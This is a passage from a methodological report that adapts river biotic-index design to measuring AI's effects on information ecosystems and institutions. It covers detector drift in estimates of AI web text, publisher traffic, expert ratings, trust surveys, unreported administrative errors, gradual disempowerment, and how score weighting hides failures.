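Emery and colleagues kept the count of diseased fish, which is a better safeguard because it lets the index register a kind of damage that is currently rare. Under Schoolmaster's condition, however, such a metric mostly adds noise until the damage occurs. Biologists could avoid this noise by reporting the count beside the index instead of including it in the total.

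### Errors that the tests don't detect

A metric can vary widely, give the same result on repeat visits and respond to disturbance, but still be consistently too high or too low. Monaghan (2016), in *Four Reasons to Question the Accuracy of a Biotic Index*, looked for this bias in 26 biotic indices, which score water life by averaging the pollution sensitivity of the animals or algae in a sample. These indices are simpler than multimetric indices but often serve as metrics within them.

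Monaghan's main example is a British system that gives 85 groups of invertebrates, nearly all of them families, a score from 1 (tolerant) to 10 (sensitive). The index for a site is a weighted average:

index = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ ÷ Σⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the relative abundance of family j and sⱼ is its score. Several features of the system can distort the average:

- Small animals tend to be more numerous, and in this system some of the smallest have the lowest scores. A typical sample contains many more midge larvae (score 2) and worms (score 1) than crayfish (score 8), which pulls the average down. A coarse net lets many of the smallest animals escape, which pushes it back up.
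- Some scores have many more families than others. If biologists record only which families are present, the average moves towards the scores that have the most families.
- Some families have the wrong score. A re-examination using 1,700 samples found that 44% of the families had scores that were too high and 24% had scores that were too low.

Raw abundance counts reduce the effect of the uneven number of families but increase the effect of body size. In data from 309 Scottish rivers, the index ranged over 8.09 points with raw counts and 5.09 with presence alone.

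In Monaghan's simulations of the British system, the combined bias generally made low values too high and the highest values too low, so bad rivers looked better than they were. At the bottom of the scale, the error could exceed 100% of the true value. These estimates depend on Monaghan's assumption that the most common sensitivity class at a site is its true value, which other researchers may dispute.

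Monaghan recommends dividing each site's index by the value for a reference site sampled in the same way, so that the biases cancel on average. But his own results suggest that they won't cancel completely, because the bias changes direction along the scale. If a damaged site has a true value of 3 and its reference site 9, but biologists measure 4 and 8, the ratio comes out as 0.50 instead of 0.33.

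Scores can also become outdated when managers change what they mean by good quality. Many tolerance scores were set when the main concern was sewage and similar waste, and an animal that tolerates sewage may not tolerate a straightened channel. The biologists who devised these systems advised revising the scores as more data became available. Agencies can then recalculate earlier years with the new scores only if they kept the original counts and not just the index values.

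## Candidate metrics for AI's effects on information

A healthy information ecosystem could mean that people's beliefs about public matters are mostly accurate, that their news comes from many independent sources, that they can trace a claim to its origin, and that somebody pays for original reporting. AI can help with one of these goals and harm another. A chatbot that answers a question correctly makes one person's beliefs more accurate, but the newspaper that did the reporting behind the answer may lose a reader who would have helped pay for it.

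### Existing proposals

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body in Zurich, set up a *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment* to identify the dimensions of a healthy information environment and evaluate existing indexes. *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis and Chan, 2026), written for IPIE, compares ten indexes that assess countries' exposure to political misinformation. Most rely on proxies, such as media structure or people's perceptions, so Esser and colleagues advise using the scores to compare countries, not to estimate how much disinformation there is.

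The Vibrant Information Barometer, from the non-profit IREX, is built much like a multimetric index. According to The Communication Initiative, panels of local professionals score 20 indicators under four principles and give evidence for each score. A different panel might score the same country differently, and researchers couldn't tell from a falling score whether AI was the cause. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025) starts from the problem ecologists had with reference conditions, which is that researchers must know what a system consisted of before they can tell how it has changed.

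The Reuters Institute surveys the public for its annual Digital News Report. The 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Trust in news stood at 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015, and weekly use of AI chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%. Press Gazette reports that use ranged from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea, and that about a fifth of respondents trusted chatbots' answers. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust what AI produces, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

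Trust is a poor metric for the health of information, even when surveys measure it accurately. If news outlets become less reliable, readers are right to trust them less, and an index that scored every fall in trust as damage would be wrong in this case.

### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers have put a lot of work into measuring the share of web text that AI writes. The most thorough study is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It covers 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They used pages archived before 2022, when AI had written almost none of the web, to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, and test collections of known origin to estimate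 how often it misses AI writing.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran one of the same detectors on 490,000 English pages from the same archive, without correcting for errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles.

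| Study | Text counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages online in August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages online in August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites newly published by mid-2025 | 35% |
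| Graphite | Articles published in early 2026 | 50% |

Some of these differences are real. Most of the web is old, so AI's share of new pages is higher than its share of all pages. The studies also define AI writing differently. Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote most of it, while Visokay and colleagues include human text that AI has edited.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used the same archive and the same open detector, about a month apart. In Pew's study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that false positive rate, if the true share were 33%, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI pages to produce Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72% of AI-written test texts, though they used a different threshold for flagging a page. Different rules about which pages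 to include may also explain part of the gap. Neither figure is a safe baseline until somebody reconciles the two.

The share of AI text varies widely across the web, and a metric needs that variation. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was 27.5% among the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% among the best connected, such as Wikimedia and the European Union. People probably visit well-connected sites more often, and so see less AI text than the overall share suggests.

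Even a perfect count of AI-generated web content would measure the stressor rather than the response. For example, a roofing company that uses AI to rewrite its home page adds to the count without misinforming anyone.

### When the detector changes

A detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some AI text, and it flags some human text. If p is the true share of AI text, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI texts it flags) and f is its false-positive rate (the share of human texts it flags), then

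reported share = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose AI writes 10% of pages, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 8% of all pages and wrongly flags 4.5%, for a total of 12.5%. Then a new AI model becomes popular, and the detector's sensitivity falls to 50%. It now flags 5% + 4.5% = 9.5% of pages. A chart of these results would show AI text declining, even though its true share hasn't changed.

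Researchers can solve the equation for the true share:

p = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Correcting the reported 9.5% with the new sensitivity of 50% gives the true share of 10%, but using the outdated 80% gives 6%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. The fall in sensitivity can also hide growth, because the true share would have to reach 16.7% before the detector reported 12.5% again.

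Real detectors can lose far more than this. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models, set them to flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on the next release. The detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 releases. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with over 99% for Meta's previous model. If every writer using AI had switched to Muse-Glimmer on the same day, the measured share of AI-assisted writing would have dropped from about 21% to 2% while the true share stayed at 20%. Because people switch gradually and use many models, an actual series would change more gradually, which would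 make the error harder to notice.

Updating the detector doesn't fully solve the problem. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and plenty of text from older models is still online. A single detector trained on all 23 versions missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% of rewrites (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer).

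False positive rates can also drift, because human writing changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested a widely used method for estimating AI's share of a body of text. The researchers trained it on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later human abstracts. It attributed 2.3% of sentences to AI in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020. The true share was close to zero in both years, so the increase was measurement error. This error will be hard to avoid, because text from before 2022 is becoming dated and researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote newer text.

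Simple word counts have a similar weakness. Bestvater and colleagues tracked several features of AI writing in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the frequency of em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, but that of a list of typical AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", barely changed, from 25.7 to 26.0. Someone following only the word list would have concluded that AI writing had stopped spreading, but newer models may just overuse different words.

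Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Pew Research Center compared the open detector with a commercial one from the same company and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. But humans wrote most of the pages, and both detectors classify the easy ones correctly. If each detector flagged 6% of pages, 96% agreement would mean they disagreed on half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 97.6% of 1,000 news articles from November 2026. That comparison is a useful check on consistency, but it can't identify AI articles that both missed.

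Visokay and colleagues account for drift in detector sensitivity more carefully than the other studies of the web, but they can't remove it. Their model lets a detector's sensitivity shift once, after 2021, and then holds it constant. They acknowledge that they rely solely on an assumption to tell a later change in sensitivity from a change in AI's true share. Their second detector also did no better than chance on actual web pages, so their estimate depends mostly on the other. They found that growth in AI's share sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Part of that acceleration could be due to newer models being easier to detect, though if they are harder to detect, the true acceleration was greater.

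The operators of an index that tracks AI text should store the original pages, test their detector on text from each major new model, and rescore the whole archive whenever they change detector versions. They should also lock the version they use, because Epoch AI notes that makers can update detectors without notice. In Epoch AI's June 2026 tests, three commercial detectors caught almost all AI text from plain prompts but missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author.

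### Readers lost to AI answers

In May 2024 Google made AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, a standard feature of its search results for US users. By early 2025 they had reached more than 100 countries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. Publishers' defenders say the summaries replace visits to the sites they draw on, while Google says they make searching easier and send people to useful pages. Earlier research on news aggregators mostly supports Google's position. For example, Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News became unavailable in Spain. But a summary, unlike an aggregator's headline and link, may contain everything the reader wanted.

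*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by Digital Content Next, their trade association. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the median publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google Search than a year earlier. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after losing 90% of its traffic. A survey of one association's members may not represent smaller or local outlets, and a comparison with the previous year does not separate AI's effect from other changes.

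Direct visits provide a partial control. A reader who types in a newspaper's address never sees Google's summary, so summaries alone should reduce search visits and leave direct visits unchanged. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that both had fallen since May 2024. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024. Some of the loss therefore probably has other causes, such as declining interest in news, unless former regular readers now ask a chatbot instead.

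The better metric is search visits relative to direct visits. If search visits fell by 20% and direct visits by 10%, search visits would have fallen by about 11% relative to direct visits (1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.90). The metric would understate AI's effect if chatbots were also drawing away direct visitors. AI Overviews launched in some countries months before others, so researchers can also use the countries that didn't yet have the feature as a baseline for that period.

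Visits matter to this index because they help fund reporting, but the two are only loosely related. A newspaper with loyal subscribers can lose a tenth of its search visitors and keep all its reporters. The number of working journalists would measure reporting more directly, although it would respond more slowly.

### Accuracy, diversity and belief

Editors could measure the accuracy of AI answers about news by putting a fixed set of questions to the main products every month and checking the answers against the original reporting. They would need to ask each question several times, because the same product can give different answers. They would also need separate results for each type of product, because AI Overviews draw on web pages found for the search, while some chatbot answers come only from what the model learned in training.

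The choice of questions can distort the result even if every check is correct. Google shows an overview only when its systems have high confidence in the answer. Suppose overviews get 5% of 80 easy questions wrong and 40% of 20 hard ones, or 12 of 100 overall. If Google stopped showing overviews for the hard questions, the error rate would drop to 5% although the model was no better. Readers might well benefit, but the index should record questions that get no overview separately from errors.

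Accuracy also has to be combined with use. In the Reuters Institute's survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. If the error rate and the number of questions per user stayed the same, the number of wrong answers people read would have grown by 43%. Even if the error rate had fallen by a quarter, people would have read more wrong answers.

The main evidence on diversity of content comes from Dolezal and colleagues. The Decoder reports that they tested six common beliefs about AI's effect on the web, using 33 monthly samples of English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. They found support for two of them, that the range of meanings narrowed and that the tone became more positive. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that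 AI text reduced factual accuracy or diversity of style.

The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a decline in accuracy. The series covers only 33 months, and many things besides AI changed in that time. The study measures AI text with a detector, so drift in the detector could make the relationship look weaker or stronger than it is. Karr's complaint about diversity indices also applies to measuring the range of meanings online. Many invented stories on unusual subjects would widen that range, just as a stream can gain diversity while its condition worsens.

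Testing people's ability to tell true from false comes closest to measuring the goal of accurate beliefs. Researchers can show people a mix of true and false headlines, then subtract the share of false ones they believe from the share of true ones they believe. Someone who believes 80% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones scores 40 points, as does a more suspicious person who believes 50% and 10%. An index should publish both shares, because a public that has stopped believing accurate news has a different problem from one that believes everything.

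Telling true headlines from false ones is a different skill from spotting AI text, which may be accurate. Scores on a headline test will also fall if this year's false headlines are harder than last year's, even if people are no worse at judging them. Repeating some headlines from year to year would help, provided they hadn't become well known in the meantime. To link a fall in scores to AI, researchers would need to compare similar people who see different amounts of AI content, but people largely choose how much of it they see.

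### Verdicts on the candidates

The table applies the main screening tests from river indices to the five candidates. The verdicts are based on judgement rather than numerical cut-offs like EPA's.

| Candidate | Range | Repeatability | Response to AI | Redundancy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of web text | Wide | Poor when models or detectors change | Measures use of AI, not its effect | Shares detector errors with the diversity study | Report beside the index |
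| Search visits to publishers, relative to direct visits | Wide | Probably good if the same sites are followed | Plausible, with other causes still possible | Low | Include provisionally |
| Accuracy of AI answers about news | Depends on the questions | Good only with fixed questions and repeated runs | Direct | Low | Include, with use reported alongside |
| Diversity of content | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some evidence for meaning, none for style | Overlaps with AI's share of text | Leave out for now |
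| Telling true from false | Probably adequate | Needs headlines in common between years | Not established | Some overlap with accuracy of answers | Include as the main outcome, without attributing changes to AI |

None of the five directly measures whether people can trace a claim to its origin. AI's share of text is a poor substitute, since an AI summary that links to its sources is easier to check than an anonymous post by a person. A better metric might be the share of news pages that give an author, a date and links to the evidence. In Pew's samples of the web as a whole, only about 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date in their code.

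## Candidate metrics for AI's effects on institutions

Effects on institutions are harder to measure than effects on work or information. They can take years to appear, and AI is usually only one of several things that have changed. An institution can also handle more work while doing its job less well, as when a court closes more cases by giving each one less thought. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers the rules governments adopt, but not whether their institutions work better or worse as a result.

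Trust in institutions can fall while AI use rises without AI being the main cause. In a US survey by AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and a Chicago research organisation, the share of adults using AI chatbots every day rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, while the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16%. But the share with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The change of president explains that pattern much better than chatbot use does.

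### Expert ratings

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, publishes some of the most detailed ratings of political institutions. Five to ten experts typically answer each question about a country, such as whether its last national election was free and fair. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine other organisations' ratings and surveys into scores for six aspects of governance, including the rule of law and government effectiveness.

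Such ratings cover most of the world, but they change slowly. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, some of whom lead V-Dem, found it hard to see any global trend in one-year changes to V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. Over the ten years to 2022, however, 32 countries had clearly declined and 11 had clearly improved. If ministries adopt software in 2026, an index built on these ratings might not register its effects until the 2030s.

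Political scientists also disagree about whether the experts' standards stay the same. V-Dem's average score for the world fell slightly in the decade to 2021. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) compared that decline with facts that take little judgement to establish. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were killed for their work. Little and Meng suggested that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these facts miss, or that experts may have become stricter after years of bad news about democracy. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards are constant over time.

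Knutsen and colleagues replied that elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil liberties gradually, and that election results are a poor guide to such changes. They added that supposedly objective facts also depend on judgement. V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions with defined answers, so general pessimism would have to affect many answers before it moved the overall score. But they conceded that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng responded that none of their critics had disputed the electoral facts, and asked why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders are not staying in power longer.

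Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether gloom affects experts' ratings in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts. About half answered a question about democracy worldwide before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the average rating was 0.31 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts also rated the trend in local restaurants, with averages of 0.63 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, a statistically significant difference.

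The experiment gives less support than Marquardt and colleagues suggest to the idea that experts can keep pessimism about the world out of their ratings of democracy. Its confidence interval for democracy runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. One survey question also exposes experts to much less pessimism than ten years of headlines do. More persuasively, the study also found that the experts' earlier ratings for V-Dem had followed their view of their own country more closely than their view of the world.

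An expert panel on AI and institutions would have the same problem, probably a worse one, because AI is constantly in the news. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates as well, going back to 1900, which gives them a wider frame of reference. The organisers of an AI panel could ask its members to rate 2015 alongside the current year, and should publish countable facts separately from judgements. Event records, such as lists of attacks on judicial independence, could supplement the panel, although combining them for comparisons between countries can be hard, according to a guide by the academic consortium Democratic Erosion (2025). None of these methods would show whether AI had caused a decline.

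### Surveys of trust

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, runs a survey that asks about AI and institutions together. About every two months, its Global Dialogues put questions to roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries. The Global Pulse is the set of questions that the project repeats to track change. Jackson, in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, describes three groups of them:

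- On the spread of AI, the survey asks how often people notice AI systems, whether their employers expect them to use AI, and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation.
- On trust, it asks about chatbots and the companies that make them, and about elected representatives, civil servants, faith leaders and family doctors.
- On impact, it asks whether particular technologies are worth their risks, and whether AI will make things such as the cost of living and free time better or worse over the next decade.

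According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. This appears to misdescribe the data. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, writing for the company that recruits the participants, reports that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* likewise describes a gap between two shares. Someone who trusts both counts towards each share, and the figures don't show which of the two that person trusts more. When a question asked for a direct comparison, a smaller share, 37%, thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives in government.

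The project calls its sample representative of the globe. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested how closely seven rounds matched the world's population. (Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project.) Their score is

score = 1 − ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is group i's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the population. A perfect match scores 1. For groups defined by country, gender and age, the seven rounds averaged 0.34. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, because there are 2,699 such groups.

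Researchers can give extra weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results noisier. Hadfield and Konya calculate that, after such weighting, an average round is only as precise as a simple random sample of 189 people. The margin of error on the 58% is then about 7 percentage points instead of 3, and two rounds would have to differ by about 10 points for the change to be statistically significant. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people preferred AI's decisions in each successive round between March and August 2025, but a slight rise over three rounds is well within the noise. The gap between 58% and 30%, however, is too large to be sampling noise.

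However, weighting by country, gender and age can't correct for the kind of person who joins an online survey panel. According to Banks, about half of the participants use AI every day by choice, while AP-NORC found that 11% of US adults use chatbots daily. The two questions differ, but the panel very likely has a much larger share of heavy users than the general public, and heavy users probably trust chatbots more.

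The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) covers 33 countries. Over 40% of people there think that governments could use AI to provide better services or save money, but a smaller share trust their governments to introduce proper safeguards. These answers are useful for tracking what the public expects but are a poor guide to performance, since most people cannot know how well a government office decides claims.

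### Workload at a scientific conference

Institutions also record their own work. Courts count new cases and rulings reversed on appeal, benefits offices count claims and overturned refusals, and scientific conferences count submitted papers. These figures are available quickly, but it is often unclear whether a change in them is good or bad.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, written before the deadline, the organisers called 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable expectation. They cited increases of 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences, and a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They said the reason was that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve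 important problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or the field.

The organisers changed the rules for 2027 to cope with this. Nobody may author more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. According to STOC's call for papers, authors must also disclose any substantial use of AI and supply a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work.

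The doubling could indicate health, because more papers may mean that researchers are solving more problems. It could also indicate strain. The programme committee has 99 members, so 1,665 submissions come to about 17 per member, compared with eight at the old level, and a paper normally needs several reviewers. The count alone supports neither conclusion, because it measures the committee's workload and not the quality of the papers it accepts.

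The new limit of five papers, the video and the loss of anonymity probably discouraged some authors, in which case the doubling understates how much AI has increased the supply of papers. STOC's totals can't be used to separate the effects of the rules from those of the AI tools, because both changed in the same year.

STOC's organisers say the conference exists to select top papers and to let researchers meet and learn about new work. Better metrics would measure how well it does each. To check selection, the organisers could send a random tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers and record how often the groups agree. This resembles a screening test for river metrics, in which the same stream is sampled twice. If agreement held steady while submissions doubled, the conference would seem to be coping. To check how well researchers learn about new work, the organisers could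 ask audience members to rate how well speakers answer questions about their papers. Until such figures exist, an index should treat submissions as a pressure on peer review, not as evidence of damage to it.

### Errors that nobody reports

Counts of errors are more closely related to an institution's function than counts of work, but they depend on somebody noticing the errors. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and 20% of those claimants appeal and win, so the office records 200 errors. It then automates its decisions, and wrong refusals rise to 1,500. Recorded errors nevertheless fall to 150, because the new letters are harder to challenge and only 10% of those claimants appeal and win.

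In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that digital administration makes this kind of silence more likely. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the formal right to decide while officials controlled which documents reached them and drafted the replies. In Niu's view, AI systems that select, rank and summarise records are taking on a similar role. Approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the evidence behind it, so officials may come to sign whatever they receive.

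Niu tested one implication with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, which gave 80 observations. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, had any entry for a country in a given year. The main predictor was the United Nations' score for the country's online public services in the previous year. Within countries, a rise of 0.1 in that score (on a scale of 0 to 1) was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. The estimate was statistically significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level. The estimate from a second model was significant at the 5% level, but that model could use only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never.

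Niu acknowledges the main limit of the data: they can't distinguish a safer government from a quieter one. Niu cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme as cases where silence hid harm. Robodebt was an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove it wrong. Both countries score very highly for digital government. But these examples are known because they eventually became scandals, so the list would not include a system that stayed quiet because it worked.

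The measures also match the theory only loosely. The database isn't limited to government, so a private company's faulty chatbot could count as an incident. The UN publishes its scores only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements of digital services. Niu reports that online services do not predict the number of incidents once at least one has occurred, but that regression uses all 80 observations, so it apparently includes the years without incidents.

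The study is a good reason to distrust low incident counts, but it doesn't show that digital governments hide their failures. If inspectors re-decided a random sample of claims each year, whether or not anyone had appealed, the measured error rate would not depend on who complains.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a larger loss that the metrics above could miss. It argues that institutions serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to fight, so it has reasons to keep them reasonably content even between elections. If AI does more of this work, those reasons weaken, even if nobody decides to ignore the public. Competition encourages automation, since an organisation that automates can outperform one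 that doesn't. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere harder to resist. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose influence over their societies without any sudden advance in AI or any attempt by AI systems to seize power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this scenario as a series of steps in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Each step could have its own metric. But the paper describes the process as non-linear, with small disruptions weakening society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. If so, slow change in the early steps would not be strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

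*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. New laws, public opposition or a lack of money could interrupt it. People would also still vote and hold public office, and AI systems that worked faithfully for individual citizens might increase those citizens' influence. Little and Meng's question about leaders staying in power is relevant here too, because governments might lose elections less often if they were ceasing to depend on people. But steady turnover would not show that governments still depend on people, because voters can replace a minister while the same software keeps drafting the ministry's decisions.

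Testing the argument would require data on how far institutions still depend on people, such as these:

| Form of dependence | Possible metric | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Share of government income that comes from taxing wages | Also changes when legislators change tax rates |
| Skills | Share of services that staff can keep running for a week without AI | Requires a real or simulated shutdown |
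| Judgement | Share of deliberately planted errors in AI drafts that officials catch | Officials may read more carefully if they expect a test |
| Ability to object | Share of wrong decisions that the people affected get overturned | Requires an audit to find the errors nobody challenged |

The share of AI drafts that officials change would be easier to collect than the share of planted errors they catch, but it is ambiguous. If officials change only 2% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading them. Planted errors distinguish these explanations, but they only cover information that is in the draft. To cover omissions, Niu proposes that AI systems record the documents they found but left out, so that reviewers can check whether some kinds of evidence never reach the person who signs.

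## Scoring, weighting and averaging, and how they hide failures

Metrics in different units, such as nine fish species and 16% omnivores, cannot be meaningfully added together. Designers first have to convert each metric to a common scale, give it a weight and choose a way to average the results. An index that combined hiring rates, errors in AI answers and wrongly refused benefit claims would need the same steps. Each step can hide a low value behind higher ones, a problem known as masking, which many ecologists call eclipsing.

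### Putting metrics on one scale

Karr's grades of 1, 3 and 5 points are the simplest kind of score. Karr considered a sample good if omnivores made up less than 20% of it and badly degraded if they made up more than 45%. On those thresholds, a stream with 19% omnivores gets 5 points and one with 21% gets 3, although a crew could easily find that much difference between two visits to the same site. A stream with 44% also gets 3.

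A continuous score avoids these jumps. The designer chooses a floor and a ceiling, and the score is the value's position between them:

score = (value − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A high share of omnivores is a bad sign, so the floor, which scores 0, would be 45% and the ceiling, which scores 1, would be 20%. A stream with 21% omnivores would then score 0.96 and one with 44% would score 0.04. Designers usually give any value beyond the ceiling a score of 1, so further improvement doesn't raise the score.

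Another method expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average site. If the average share of omnivores is 30% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a stream with 20% scores +1, because a lower share is better. This method needs no floor or ceiling, but it compares sites only with one another. If the share of omnivores rose by 10 points in every stream and analysts recalculated the average, all the scores would stay the same. The scores also have no upper limit, so one extremely high score can offset several low ones.

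Blocksom (2003), in *A Performance Comparison of Metric Scoring Methods for a Multimetric Index*, tested six scoring methods on an invertebrate index for small streams in the Mid-Atlantic highlands of the United States. Some methods scored in steps and others on a continuous scale, and they set the expected value of each metric in different ways. The choice of method affected the index's variability, both over time and within samples, more than its response to site condition. Variability limits how many condition classes an index can distinguish. The best method overall was a continuous scale that took the 95th percentile of all sites as the expected value. Blocksom tested only one index in one region, so this method may not be best elsewhere, and designers of other indices have reason to compare methods.

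Using a percentile keeps one exceptional site from setting the whole scale, but the percentile can drift over time, like other standards based on current sites.

The choice of floor can affect a score as much as the choice of ceiling. The 19% shortfall among young US workers in exposed occupations leaves their employment at 81% of its expected level. With a ceiling of 100%, that scores 0.62 if the floor is 50% and 0.24 if the floor is 75%. The Human Development Index has a floor of 20 years for life expectancy, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) justify on the grounds that no country had a lower life expectancy in the 20th century. Designers of an AI index have no comparable historical record for setting a floor.

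### Stated weights and actual influence

In an average, a metric's weight only sets how much of that metric makes up for a loss in another, but people often take it to mean how important the metric is. Kovacic lists both meanings in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) compared the stated weights of an index's components with their actual influence. For each component, they estimated how much less the totals would vary, on average, if every country had the same value for that component. They then scaled the results to add up to 1.

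One reason for a mismatch is that some components vary more than others. Suppose an index averages two unrelated components with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the first component accounts for 400 ÷ (400 + 25), or 94%, of the variation in the total, although it has only half the weight. Correlations between components are another reason. These are the most telling results from the three indices that Becker and colleagues examined:

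| Index | Component | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.303 |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.276 |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 0.143 | 0.017 |
| Water Retention Index | Slope of the land | 0.20 | 0.313 |
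| Water Retention Index | Percolation to groundwater | 0.20 | 0.096 |

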